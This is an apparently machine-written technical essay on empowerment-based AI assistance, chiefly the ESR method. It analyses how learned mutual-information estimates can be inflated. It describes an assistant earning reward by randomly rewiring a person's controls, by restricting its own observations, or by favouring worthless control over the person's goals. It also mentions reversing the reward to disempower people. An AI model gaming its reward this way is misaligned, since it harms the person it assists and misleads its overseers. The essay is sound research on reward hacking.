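# Can an AI assistant inflate learned estimates of human empowerment?

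## Empowerment, mutual information and learned estimators

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can change what the agent later finds around it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a general-purpose drive for animals and artificial creatures, one that favours having options regardless of what they are for. Later researchers applied the measure to people, with an AI assistant acting to raise the empowerment of the person it works with. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, find this approach attractive because the assistant need not first infer what the person wants. For example, moving a box out of a corridor helps the person who walks there, wherever she is going.

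Outside toy settings, nobody can compute empowerment, so a neural network has to estimate it from recorded behaviour. Training then pushes the assistant towards whatever raises this estimate, which can rise even if the person gains nothing. How far the estimate can be inflated this way depends on what empowerment is and how the estimators calculate it.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

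Suppose a hallway has four buttons, each of which leads reliably to its own room, and a person presses all four equally often. An observer who has not seen the press is uncertain which button it was. Information theory measures that uncertainty by the entropy, H(A) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), which for four equally likely buttons is ln 4 = 1.39 nats, or 2 bits. (Natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.) Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and a later state S′ it is

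I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′),

where the last term is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the observer knows the state. Seeing the room settles which button the person pressed, so nothing remains and the mutual information is the full 1.39 nats. If the buttons do nothing, she stands in the hallway whichever one she presses, the observer learns nothing from finding her there, and the mutual information is 0. Unreliable buttons fall in between. If each leads to its own room 70% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time, the figure is 0.45 nats.

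All these numbers are for someone who presses the buttons equally often. If she only ever went to the kitchen, there would be no uncertainty about where she ends up, and the mutual information would be 0 even if every button worked. Channel capacity does not depend on her habits, because it is the maximum of the mutual information I(A; S′) over all action distributions p(a). For the four working buttons, it is 1.39 nats.

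### Empowerment and effective empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to the agent's sensor reading n steps later. It depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does, and is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses. Under this definition, only effects the agent can sense count. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will but never perceives the result, that ability adds nothing to her empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can observe the firing. Work on assistants usually replaces the sensor reading with the state of the environment.

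Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their survey *Empowerment* that when every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. This gives the value of ln 4 for the buttons. In a maze, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares the agent can get to in n steps.

An assistant in training has no view of everything a person could do. It has records of what she did. Myers and colleagues therefore use effective empowerment, the mutual information between the actions a person actually takes and later states, under her current behaviour. Their full objective adds this up over time:

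E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ].

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, sₜ is the state at that time, and s⁺ is a state a random number of steps later. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives more weight to the near future. They say they made the switch because only samples from the current behaviour are available. They also consider it an advantage that the measure counts control over the things this person does rather than over everything conceivable.

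Effective empowerment can never exceed empowerment, but it has the drawback of changing when a person's habits change. A person who presses the kitchen button 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time has an effective empowerment of 0.94 nats. An assistant that got her to press all four with equal probability would raise the figure to 1.39 without giving her any new options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) points out that people who pursue a goal rationally tend to act predictably, while a high information score requires unpredictable action.

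### Why exact computation fails

Counting works only in a world without chance. For noisy worlds, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which searches for the best probabilities with which to choose actions. It starts by giving every action the same probability. For each action, it then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of that action's results and the average distribution over all actions. This divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The algorithm multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its divergence, rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one, and repeats. This shifts probability from redundant actions to those with distinctive results. Once the probabilities stop changing, the average of the divergences, weighted by those probabilities, is the capacity.

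In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) worked out that the computation needed to calculate empowerment exactly grows as Nⁿ × S², for N actions, n steps and S states. Five actions over five steps in a 20-by-20 grid give 3,125 sequences and 400 states, which a computer handles easily. A 20-by-20 image of black and white pixels, however, has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 121 digits. The algorithm also needs the exact probability of each result of each action, and a learning system in an unfamiliar environment does not know these probabilities. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) still assumes that exact computation is generally infeasible in large state spaces.

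The capacity can be calculated directly in some special cases. When actions have roughly linear effects and the noise is Gaussian, the standard method is water-filling, which divides a limited amount of effort among the directions in which actions can move the outcome. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) computes empowerment this way, adding sensor noise to keep the capacity finite. These linear and Gaussian conditions do not hold for a person in a kitchen or at a computer.

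Effective empowerment removes the search over ways of acting, but calculating it still requires the probability of each later state, with and without knowledge of the person's action. Myers and colleagues point out that a direct calculation would also need the person's policy, meaning the probability that she takes each action in each situation. The assistant does not have access to this policy.

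### Decoders, critics and InfoNCE

An indirect route starts from the observer in the hallway. If the room gives away the button, the buttons have distinct effects. So one can train a network, the decoder, to assign probabilities to the possible actions given the later state, and see how well it does. Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, turned this into a variational lower bound, a formula whose expected value never exceeds the true mutual information:

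I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + E[ log q(A | S′) ].

Here q is the probability the decoder gives to the action the person took. The difference between the two sides is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's. This divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side never exceeds the left, and it is zero when the decoder is perfect. With four working buttons, a perfect decoder gives the pressed button probability 1, and the bound equals ln 4. A half-trained decoder that gives the pressed button probability 0.7 yields ln 4 + ln 0.7 = 1.03 nats, an underestimate. With dead buttons, the best decoder gives each button probability 1/4, and the bound is 0.

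H(A), the entropy of the actions, is known when the learning system picks the actions itself, but it has to be estimated when a person picks them. An estimate that is too high can raise the whole expression above the true value.

Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, show how to get rid of the term. They replace the decoder with a critic, a network f(a, s′) that only scores how well an action and a later state belong together, and they build the decoder's probabilities out of its scores. The entropy cancels, leaving

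I(A; S′) ≥ E[ f(A, S′) ] − E[ log Z(S′) ], with Z(s′) = E[ exp f(A, s′) ].

The first term is the average score of true pairs. The average in Z runs over actions drawn without regard to the state, so the second term offsets high scores that the critic gives to true and random pairs alike. Adding 10 to every score leaves the estimate unchanged, because the second term subtracts the 10. But Z is an average over everything the person might have done, and nobody can compute it exactly either. Poole and colleagues note that one popular estimator replaces this average with a sample average and so produces numbers that are neither upper nor lower bounds.

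InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, gets round this by turning the problem into a multiple-choice test. Take one action and K candidate states. One of them really followed the action and the rest come from other moments in the record. The critic scores all K, and the loss rewards it for scoring the true partner above the others. The resulting bound is

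I(A; S′) ≥ E[ log ( exp f(a, s′₁) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ exp f(a, s′ⱼ) ) ) ],

where s′₁ is the true partner and the sum runs over all K candidates. The original derivation relied on an approximation, and Poole and colleagues later proved the bound without it.

In the buttons example, let K be 2, so the candidates are the room the person entered and one room drawn at random. Three times in four, the rooms differ, a perfect critic separates them, and the expression equals ln 2. One time in four, the draw is the same room, no critic can tell the two apart, and the expression equals 0. The average is 0.52 nats, but the true value is 1.39. More candidates narrow the gap, though the InfoNCE estimate can never exceed log K.

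A valid lower bound on mutual information can still be a poor estimate of it. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue that InfoNCE should not count as a mutual-information estimator at all. They propose a modified version that gives more accurate values, but found that it did not improve the representations that networks learn from such training. This suggests that InfoNCE is popular for reasons other than accuracy. Accuracy still matters, however, when the estimate itself is used as a reward.

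### Two training loops

Training an assistant on such an estimate alternates between two loops. The measuring loop draws states, actions and later states from the record and adjusts the estimator to raise the bound, which changes nothing in the person's surroundings. The acting loop uses the estimator's output as the reward and adjusts the assistant's policy through reinforcement learning to increase that reward. The new policy changes what happens to the person, and this new experience is added to the record before the measuring loop resumes.

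The pattern goes back to Barber and Agakov, who alternated between improving a decoder and improving the communication channel. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) gives a simple example, in which an agent on a grid has 30 numbered options that at first mean nothing. The agent picks an option at random, acts, and stops somewhere. An inference network then assigns probabilities to the 30 options given the stopping place, and the agent's reward is ln 30 plus the logarithm of the probability of the option it picked. The reward is high only if the network can infer the option from the stopping place, and over time the options come to lead to different, well-separated parts of the grid.

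In that experiment, one agent both chooses the options and learns to carry them out. With an assistant, as in Myers and colleagues' method, ESR, the person chooses the actions and the assistant's policy shapes what follows from them. The assistant can earn reward by arranging things so that the person's actions have more distinct consequences, or by steering towards situations where the estimator's output is high for some other reason, and the acting loop doesn't distinguish between the two.

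Barber and Agakov's scheme had some protection against this. Both of its steps raise the same lower bound, so once the bound exceeds the old true value, the mutual information must have grown. The protection holds only while the reward is a real lower bound, computed on data from the current policy, with enough samples to average out the noise. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write, "Rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement", but they do not test this principle. Myers and colleagues list as a limitation of ESR that an agent able to restrict the information in its own observations might engage in reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend.

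### Three ways a score can rise without a real gain

A real gain is an increase in what the person can bring about, as measured by something other than the estimator optimized in training. A score can rise without a real gain through overestimation, worthless control or misranking.

*Overestimation* means that the estimate exceeds the true mutual information. An example is an estimate of 1 nat when the buttons are dead and the true value is zero. This is the simplest form of estimate inflation, a rise in the estimated value without a matching rise in the true mutual information. A valid lower bound would rule out overestimation on average, but an implementation can fail to be a valid bound, for instance if it misestimates the entropy of a person's actions or takes a sample average in the wrong place.

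*Worthless control* can raise the estimate even when the estimator is accurate, because the true mutual information rises for outcomes that have no value to the person. Klyubin and colleagues recognized this from the start. In their example, an animal lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes can see. If empowerment is the criterion, the animal will keep both the flash and the eyes, even if the flash is useless.

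Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have proved that the effect can be arbitrarily large. In their worked example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. Under one assistant policy, she can operate seven switches, but every goal is blocked. She can flip one switch or none at each move, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Under the other policy, the switches don't work, but the goals are open. She can reach one of the four goals at the first, second or third move, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. Her empowerment is therefore higher under the first policy, even though it prevents her from reaching any of her possible goals.

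The proof concerns capacity, and effective empowerment would do better on this particular example. The same paper notes that someone who keeps pursuing her goals and ignores the switches generates no information with them. This protection lasts only until she starts to play with the switches. Effective empowerment also fails on the paper's second construction, in which a working interface delivers whichever of two goals she chooses 90% of the time and a rewired one delivers the wrong goal just as often. Both score 0.9 bits. If the rewired version became perfectly reliable, its score would rise to 1 bit, while a person who pressed as before would never get the goal she wanted. She might relearn the controls, but the score would not reflect the loss or the recovery.

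These constructed cases do not show how often the problem would arise in practice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared empowerment with a score based on the chance of attaining each goal, using 50,000 randomly generated one-step situations. Every outcome was a possible goal, which favours agreement between the two measures, but they still ranked the situations only moderately alike, with a rank correlation of 0.58 (1 would be perfect agreement).

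*Misranking* means that the estimator places a worse situation above a better one. This can happen even when no estimate exceeds the true value. For example, one building might have four working buttons and a perfect decoder, while another has eight working buttons and a decoder that gives the true button a probability of only 0.4. The bound is 1.39 nats for the first and ln 8 + ln 0.4 = 1.16 nats for the second, so an assistant that follows the bound will move the person into the building with four working buttons.

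The most important version comes from saturation, when the estimator is so close to its ceiling that it can barely register differences. With two candidates, a perfect InfoNCE critic gives 0.6925 nats for a thousand rooms and 0.6931 for ten thousand. The order is still right, but a real difference of 2.3 nats has shrunk to less than a thousandth of a nat, so a tiny error in the critic can reverse the order. An assistant could then take away nine tenths of the person's options and still get a higher score.

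Mohamed and Rezende note that when their decoder-based estimates are used to choose actions, what matters is their order. In a small two-room world where they could compute the exact values, the estimates correlated almost perfectly with those values but did not quite match them. Comparing estimates with exact values can reveal misranking and overestimation, but not worthless control, because in that case the two agree. Detecting worthless control requires looking at what the person can achieve.

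## How an assistant is trained on a learned estimate of human control

Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR) applies the measuring loop and the acting loop to a person and her assistant. A successor representation is a learned encoding of which states are likely to follow from a given state and action. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* combines these encodings into an estimate of the person's effective empowerment and uses that estimate as the assistant's reward.

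### Three representations

ESR trains three neural networks, each of which turns its input into a vector (a list of 100 numbers in the gridworld experiments):

- φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) encodes the current state s, the assistant's action aᴿ (R for robot) and the person's action aᴴ.
- φ′(s, aᴿ) encodes the state and the assistant's action but leaves out the person's.
- ψ(g) encodes a later state g.

ESR has two critics, which score how well a later state fits a given moment. Each score is the inner product of two vectors, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The informed critic, φᵀψ, uses the person's action at that moment, while the uninformed critic, φ′ᵀψ, does not.

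Both critics learn from the same record. ESR draws N moments from it, each with a state that came a random number of steps later, and adjusts the networks to maximize

L = Σᵢ [ log ( exp(xᵢᵀyᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢᵀyⱼ) ) + log ( exp(xᵢᵀyᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼᵀyᵢ) ) ].

Here xᵢ is the vector φ or φ′ for moment i, and yᵢ is the vector ψ for the state that followed it. ESR computes L once for each critic and adds the results. The first logarithm is the InfoNCE test with N candidates. The second is the reverse test, in which the critic is given a later state and picks the moment that led to it. L is called the symmetrized InfoNCE loss because it includes both directions.

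With enough data and a flexible enough network, the scores settle at

φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ)ᵀψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / (C₁ P(g)) ]

φ′(s, aᴿ)ᵀψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, aᴿ) / (C₂ P(g)) ].

P(g) is how often the state g appears as a later state in the whole record, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Each score measures how much more likely g is given that critic's inputs than it is overall.

### From two scores to a reward

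Effective empowerment does not depend on how common a state is overall. It depends on how much the person's action changes the odds. Subtracting the uninformed score from the informed one removes P(g) and leaves

(φ − φ′)ᵀψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / P(g | s, aᴿ) ] + log (C₂/C₁).

In the hallway with four working buttons, a person presses the kitchen button. If she is in the kitchen at one in eight of the recorded moments, the informed critic's score for the kitchen is ln(1 ÷ 1/8) = 2.08, ignoring constants. The uninformed critic receives her location but not the button she pressed. Each room has a one in four chance of coming next, so its score is ln(1/4 ÷ 1/8) = 0.69. The difference is 1.39 nats, the correct value for four reliable buttons. If the buttons are dead, the one she presses gives no information about the next room, so the two scores are equal and the difference is 0.

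Myers and colleagues treat the leftover log(C₂/C₁) as harmless, on the ground that it shifts every reward by the same amount. They then use the difference directly as the assistant's reward:

r = ( φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) − φ′(s, aᴿ) )ᵀ ψ(g).

Each reward comes from a single later state, so it is noisy and can be negative. With buttons that work 70% of the time, the assistant receives ln(0.7/0.25) = 1.03 when the person reaches the room she pressed for and ln(0.1/0.25) = −0.92 when she ends up in a different one. These rewards average 0.45 nats, which is the true mutual information.

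The assistant's reward is therefore a difference between raw critic scores. InfoNCE trains the critics, but ESR computes the reward without the comparison with other candidates, so the reward is not the InfoNCE bound. This removes the log K ceiling, so perfect critics give the full 1.39 nats for the four buttons even if they trained with only two candidates. It also removes the guarantee that the estimate stays below the true value on average. For example, adding 10 to every informed score would leave the InfoNCE loss unchanged but raise the reward by 10. The reward could still be too high even if each critic underestimated its own quantity, because an uninformed score that is too low makes the difference too high.

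Myers and colleagues also tried an alternative that avoids the noise of sampling a later state. If the vectors ψ(g) follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the average reward has a closed form proportional to exp(½‖φ‖²)(φ − φ′)ᵀφ, where ‖φ‖ is the length of the vector φ. This version worked less well, which they attributed to the extra structure it requires of the representations.

### What the reward measures when the critics are perfect

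The paper's derivation omits the assistant's action from the final ratio, P(g | s, aᴴ)/P(g | s), but the networks receive that action as input, which changes what the reward measures. Suppose the assistant rewires the four buttons at random at the moment the person presses one. She has no control over where she ends up, so her effective empowerment is 0. But both critics receive the new wiring as part of the assistant's action. If they are perfect, the informed critic gives the outcome a probability of 1 and the uninformed critic gives it 1/4. The assistant then receives the full reward of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, as if the person had complete control over which of the four outcomes occurred.

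The obvious remedy is to hide the assistant's action from the critics. When Myers and colleagues tried this in a gridworld, the assistant learned much less well, especially with many obstacles. They suspect that knowing the action makes the estimate less noisy and the true later states easier to pick out. An assistant that can only move blocks one square at a time has few ways to scramble the effects of a person's actions, so letting the critics see its action may do no harm there. An assistant that controls a software interface would have more ways to scramble those effects.

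The paper also describes mutual information geometrically. Each action the person could take leads to a distribution over later states, and these distributions are the corners of a shape. The paper treats mutual information as the distance from the shape's centre to its farthest corner, so an assistant that raises it enlarges the range of futures open to her. This holds for channel capacity, where the actions have the probabilities that maximize the information, but not in general for effective empowerment, which is the average distance to the corners, weighted by how often the person takes each action. For the person who presses the kitchen button 70% of the time, the farthest corner is 2.30 nats away, but her effective empowerment is 0.94 nats. A change in her habits can therefore raise the average without enlarging the shape.

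### The training loop

Training starts with a random assistant and untrained networks, and then repeats three steps. The person and the assistant act together for an episode, which goes into a store of past experience. The three representations train on this store with the contrastive loss. Finally, the assistant's policy trains on the reward r using soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that seeks high total reward over time and adds a bonus for keeping the policy's actions varied. (The "critic" in its name is another network, which predicts future reward. It plays no part in estimating mutual information.)

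Because the store contains experience from earlier versions of the assistant, the critics may reflect a blend of its old and new behaviour. In the hallway, rewiring the buttons at random earns the same reward r as leaving them alone, so the bonus for variety would favour rewiring.

The reward depends on the situation, so an assistant does better if it plans ahead. Myers and colleagues compared their usual assistant, which has a discount factor of 0.9, with a greedy one that maximizes only the next reward. The greedy assistant did far worse in the gridworld.

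### The theorem and its limits

An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment never learns what the person wants. Myers and colleagues nevertheless state a theorem that connects the two:

√E ≤ (β/e) J.

E is the person's effective empowerment, added up over time. J is her average reward across all the things she might want, on a scale from 0 to 1. β measures how reliably she chooses well, and e is about 2.718. Rearranging the inequality gives J ≥ (e/β)√E, so high effective empowerment guarantees her at least some reward. The guarantee weakens as she gets better at choosing, because β is in the denominator.

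The theorem assumes that every state is reachable, and that the human's possible rewards are spread uniformly over the states, so that no state is more likely to matter to her than any other. It also assumes that she is noisily rational, meaning that she chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the future reward she can expect after that action. The theorem holds only for a discount factor close enough to 1.

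With a discount factor close to 1, the later state is usually so far ahead that a single action no longer influences it. The human's action still helps predict that state, but only because it provides evidence about her reward, which determines where she will spend her time. An observer therefore can't learn more about the distant future from her action than he learns about her reward. This is the first half of the proof, and it shows that the theorem's "empowerment" is, in the limit, closer to a measure of how easily an observer can infer her goals than to a measure of what her actions cause.

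The second half of the proof has to show that her actions can reveal much about her reward only if she is collecting a lot of it. A lemma shows that if her options are worth between 0 and 1, her choices can reveal at most (β/e)² nats about her reward. The published proof then multiplies this upper bound by the square of her expected reward, which is less than 1, without justifying the reduction. The reduced bound can fail. Suppose β is 1 and she has two actions, one worth 1 and the other 0, each equally likely to be the better one. She picks the better action 73% of the time, which reveals 0.11 nats about her reward, but the reduced bound is only 0.07. The lemma does support an upper bound that depends on the difference in value between her best and worst options. That bound is less closely tied to the reward she actually gets, so the theorem is better read as a motivation for ESR than as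 a guarantee.

Two problems would remain even if the proof were flawless. First, E is the true effective empowerment, so an assistant that raises the estimate without raising E does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. Second, the assumption of uniform rewards excludes worthless control by definition. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count ESR among the methods vulnerable to their switchboard example, in which the person can operate seven switches while all her goals are blocked. If she is as likely to care about the position of a switch as about anything else, the switches are not worthless and the example fails, but most people do not have such preferences. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that other distributions of rewards would need a correction term favouring the states people are more likely to want, but an assistant that does not infer goals cannot supply one.

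### What ESR achieved in simulation

The experiments use two benchmarks from earlier work. In the first, a simulated person crosses a grid to reach a goal square while the assistant moves blocks that may be in her way. The main comparison is with AvE, an older empowerment method based on how widely random simulated futures spread out. With two blocks, ESR and AvE ended up with about the same task reward, and AvE learned faster. With five, seven or ten blocks, ESR earned considerably more, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random.

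The second benchmark is Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen and need to avoid getting in each other's way. The "human" was a policy trained to imitate recorded play. The table gives the average task reward with each kind of assistant. The "reward inference" assistant first tries to work out what its partner wants.

| Kitchen layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
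|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 69.26 |

The random assistant is the most useful baseline because the other two methods did worse than random in Cramped Room. ESR outperformed it by 21% in Asymmetric Advantages, 40% in Coordination Ring and 32% in Cramped Room. In Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait until its partner had put an onion in an empty pot and then add one itself, although another pot was already nearly full. Myers and colleagues interpret this as the assistant following the human's lead.

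These gains are real within the simulation, because the assistant never saw the task reward and so cannot have earned its scores merely by fooling its own estimator. It is unclear how well they would carry over to people, because no human took part, and a policy that imitates old recordings does not get confused, annoyed or bored. The Overcooked comparison also lacks an assistant that stands still. A partner who moves at random gets in the way in a cramped kitchen, so outperforming one does not prove that the simulated human was better off than it would have been alone.

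The results are weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate. In its gridworld section, the paper cites the higher task reward as evidence that the representations estimate empowerment effectively. But a useful assistant needs only a reward that ranks better situations above worse ones, and the estimate could do that even if it were far too high everywhere. The paper also plots the estimate during training in a small grid, where it quickly becomes positive and stays positive. It gives no exact empowerment values for comparison, so the plot can't show whether the estimate is inflated.

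### The authors' warnings

With ESR, the assistant must observe the person's actions and learn by trial and error while working with her. The method also assumes that they have the same view of the world. Myers and colleagues warn that an agent able to restrict its own observations might hack its reward. They don't explain how, but one possible mechanism is easy to see from conditional mutual information.

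Suppose a person opens her umbrella whenever it rains, and it rains half the time. An assistant that can see the sky already knows whether the street will be wet, so her umbrella adds no information and the mutual information is 0. If the assistant turns its camera away from the sky, the umbrella becomes a perfect predictor of the wet street, and the mutual information rises to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, the same as if she controlled the rain. Accurate critics would still produce this increase, because the umbrella does predict the street once the sky is out of view. Neither benchmark gives the assistant a camera it can turn, so the experiments do not test this danger.

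The paper's discussion of safety raises a different worry, that greater empowerment may conflict with what the person wants. Its example is a family whose decision to have a child leaves them fewer options for holidays, though no assistant should obstruct that decision. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) met a related problem in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, where they used empowerment to help a single agent explore. They note that a plain empowerment reward can keep an agent from leaving places where it has many options, and they changed their bonus so that it does not penalize leaving. ESR has no such adjustment. It rewards the assistant at every step, so the assistant may get more reward by keeping a person's options open than by letting her commit to one.

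Someone could also reverse the sign of the reward to train an assistant that minimizes a person's influence. Myers and colleagues mention political opponents as possible targets.

### Work since ESR

Later projects also assist users without inferring their goals, but the main ones replace the contrastive reward. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) train assistants in gridworlds to raise a user's effective empowerment, which they estimate by running the simulation forward many times. This method requires a simulator but no learned critic. They study how the assistance affects a bystander with her own goals in the same grid. Depending on the setup, the bystander had less effective empowerment than under a reference assistant (one that acts at random, for example) in 27% to 96% of the generated environments. An accurate estimate would not have prevented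 this, because the assistant's reward did not include her.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so text that is easy to predict can carry little of the writer's influence. The method uses a language model to estimate how likely a continuation is, selects the longest one whose likelihood stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write such passages, leaving the programmer the parts that require a decision. Because the training set comes from existing human data, the assistant has far less opportunity than ESR's assistant to search for behaviour that the measure overrates.

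Researchers have also used contrastive estimates outside assistance. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures how much influence language-model agents have over their surroundings. It cites ESR's theorem, with the uniform-reward assumption, as a reason to treat that influence as a sign of capability. Garg and colleagues adapted this estimator to simulated robots as a baseline for their own method. They could not compute the true values, so they judged the estimator's map of a maze by eye and found it reasonable but noisy, with only the coarser trends visible. An assistant trained on such a map would choose between neighbouring situations partly based on noise.

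## Why large amounts of control cannot be measured from samples

A modest record of a person's behaviour is enough to measure her control over outcomes if she can bring about only a few different ones. But if she can bring about millions, most of them will appear in the record once or never, so nobody can tell from it how many there are. InfoNCE estimates then level off at a fixed maximum, and estimators without that maximum become erratic. Either way, an assistant trained on the estimate gets little usable information about whether the person's control has grown or shrunk.

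### The log K ceiling

InfoNCE compares the score of the true partner with the average over all K candidates, and the true partner is one of the K. If f₁ is its score and f₂ to f_K are the scores of the random candidates, the formula can be rewritten as

log ( exp f₁ / ( (1/K) Σⱼ exp fⱼ ) ) = log K + log ( exp f₁ / (exp f₁ + exp f₂ + … + exp f_K) ).

The numerator of the last fraction, exp f₁, is also one of the terms in its denominator, so the fraction cannot exceed 1 and its logarithm cannot exceed 0. The result therefore cannot exceed log K, however high the critic scores the true partner. This limit is 4.85 nats for K = 128 and 5.55 nats, or 8 bits, for K = 256. Each doubling of K raises it by 0.69 nats.

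Taking the true pair out of the denominator removes the ceiling, but the estimate is then no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. Poole and colleagues show that if the exact probability of each outcome is known and used as the critic, the formula without the true pair becomes an upper bound. This bound can be useless, because when no other action in the batch could have led to the same outcome, the denominator is zero and the bound is infinite.

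To see how the ceiling affects actual values, suppose a person's actions lead reliably to a number of equally likely outcomes, the critic is perfect and K is 256. The critic can go wrong only when chance has put copies of the true outcome among the other 255 candidates. If there are M copies, 1 + M candidates share the top score, and the formula gives ln 256 − ln(1 + M). Averaging over M gives these values, in nats:

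| Equally likely outcomes | True mutual information | InfoNCE with a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.16 | 4.03 |
| 256 | 5.55 | 4.97 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 5.55 |

Going from a thousand outcomes to a million adds 6.9 nats of real control, but the estimate rises by only 0.17. Adding a fifth working button to a hallway that has four would raise the estimate by 0.22. An assistant rewarded with this estimate would therefore gain more by adding the button than by increasing the person's options from a thousand to a million somewhere else.

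The estimate can fall well below the true value even when the ceiling is high enough. With 256 outcomes, the true value and the ceiling are both 5.55 nats, but the estimate with a perfect critic is 4.97 nats. Ryu and colleagues point out that InfoNCE never reaches the true value for any finite K.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, found similar flattening with images. They estimated the information shared between an image and its top rows, then added a second, unrelated image with its own top rows, which doubles the true value. Once more than a few rows were visible, InfoNCE and the other critic-based estimators they tested gave much less than double, and with many rows the estimate hardly rose.

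Increasing the number of candidates, K, raises the largest value InfoNCE can register, but K must be at least a million to reach 13.8 nats, and scoring every pair in a batch of a million takes 10¹² comparisons. A critic like ESR's, which encodes each item separately and takes inner products, reduces the computation per comparison but not the number of comparisons.

### A limit on every estimator

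A cleverer formula might be expected to avoid the ceiling. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that none can do so and still be a dependable lower bound. Their theorem covers any procedure that turns N samples into a number, provided that for every possible distribution the number is at or below the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. Such a procedure is called a distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound. For N of at least 50, the theorem says that, whatever the distribution, the number will be at most

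2 ln N + 5

with probability at least 96%. With a million samples, the limit is 32.6 nats.

The proof uses the fact that samples from a distribution with enormous entropy can look just like samples from one with much less. Mutual information between discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either one, so a guarantee that the mutual information is large also guarantees that the entropy is large. Suppose a record contains a thousand samples, all different. They might come from 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely outcomes, with an entropy of 230 nats, or from just 34 million, with an entropy of 17.3 nats. Even with 34 million outcomes, a thousand draws contain no repeats 98.5% of the time. Without prior knowledge of the outcomes, a procedure can only use repeats to tell the two cases apart, and this record has none. Any lower bound it reports must be at most 17.3 nats to be reliable in the second case,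 so it will also report at most 17.3 nats in the first, where the true entropy is 230.

When outcomes are not equally likely, McAllester and Stratos build the look-alike by keeping the most common outcomes unchanged and spreading the remaining probability evenly over a limited number of rare ones. The number of outcomes they need grows with N², whose logarithm gives the 2 ln N.

Real activities can easily exceed this limit. Suppose a person types fifty characters, chooses freely among thirty keys each time, and sees exactly what she typed on the screen. The mutual information between her keystrokes and the screen is 50 × ln 30, or about 170 nats. Certifying this amount without assumptions would take about 7 × 10³⁵ samples of whole fifty-character texts.

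With assumptions, far fewer samples may be enough. If the keystrokes are known to be independent, the problem splits into fifty small ones of 3.4 nats each, and a few thousand keystrokes would be plenty. McAllester and Stratos do not rule out bounds that rely on such knowledge. Splitting can help even without independence, because the information in a sequence is the sum of what each part adds to the parts before it. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) takes this general approach with images, where it considers true values above log K likely. But people's keystrokes depend on one another, so the estimate for each later part must take the earlier parts into account.

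Knowing the entropy of the actions also helps, because it makes the decoder bound usable. If a computer picks the fifty characters at random, their entropy is 170 nats by construction, and a decoder that reads them off the screen can confirm nearly that much control in a modest number of trials. But nobody knows the entropy of a person's typing, and the look-alike argument applies to that entropy. A large amount of control is therefore much harder to certify for a person than for a random number generator.

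### The difference of entropies

McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee instead. Their difference-of-entropies estimator starts from the definition I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′) and fits two predictive models. One predicts the person's action with no other information, and the other predicts it from the later state. Each model's cross-entropy is the average of −log q over the actions she took, where q is the probability the model gave each action. It is at least as large as the corresponding entropy, and equals it when the model's probabilities are correct. The estimate is the first cross-entropy minus the second.

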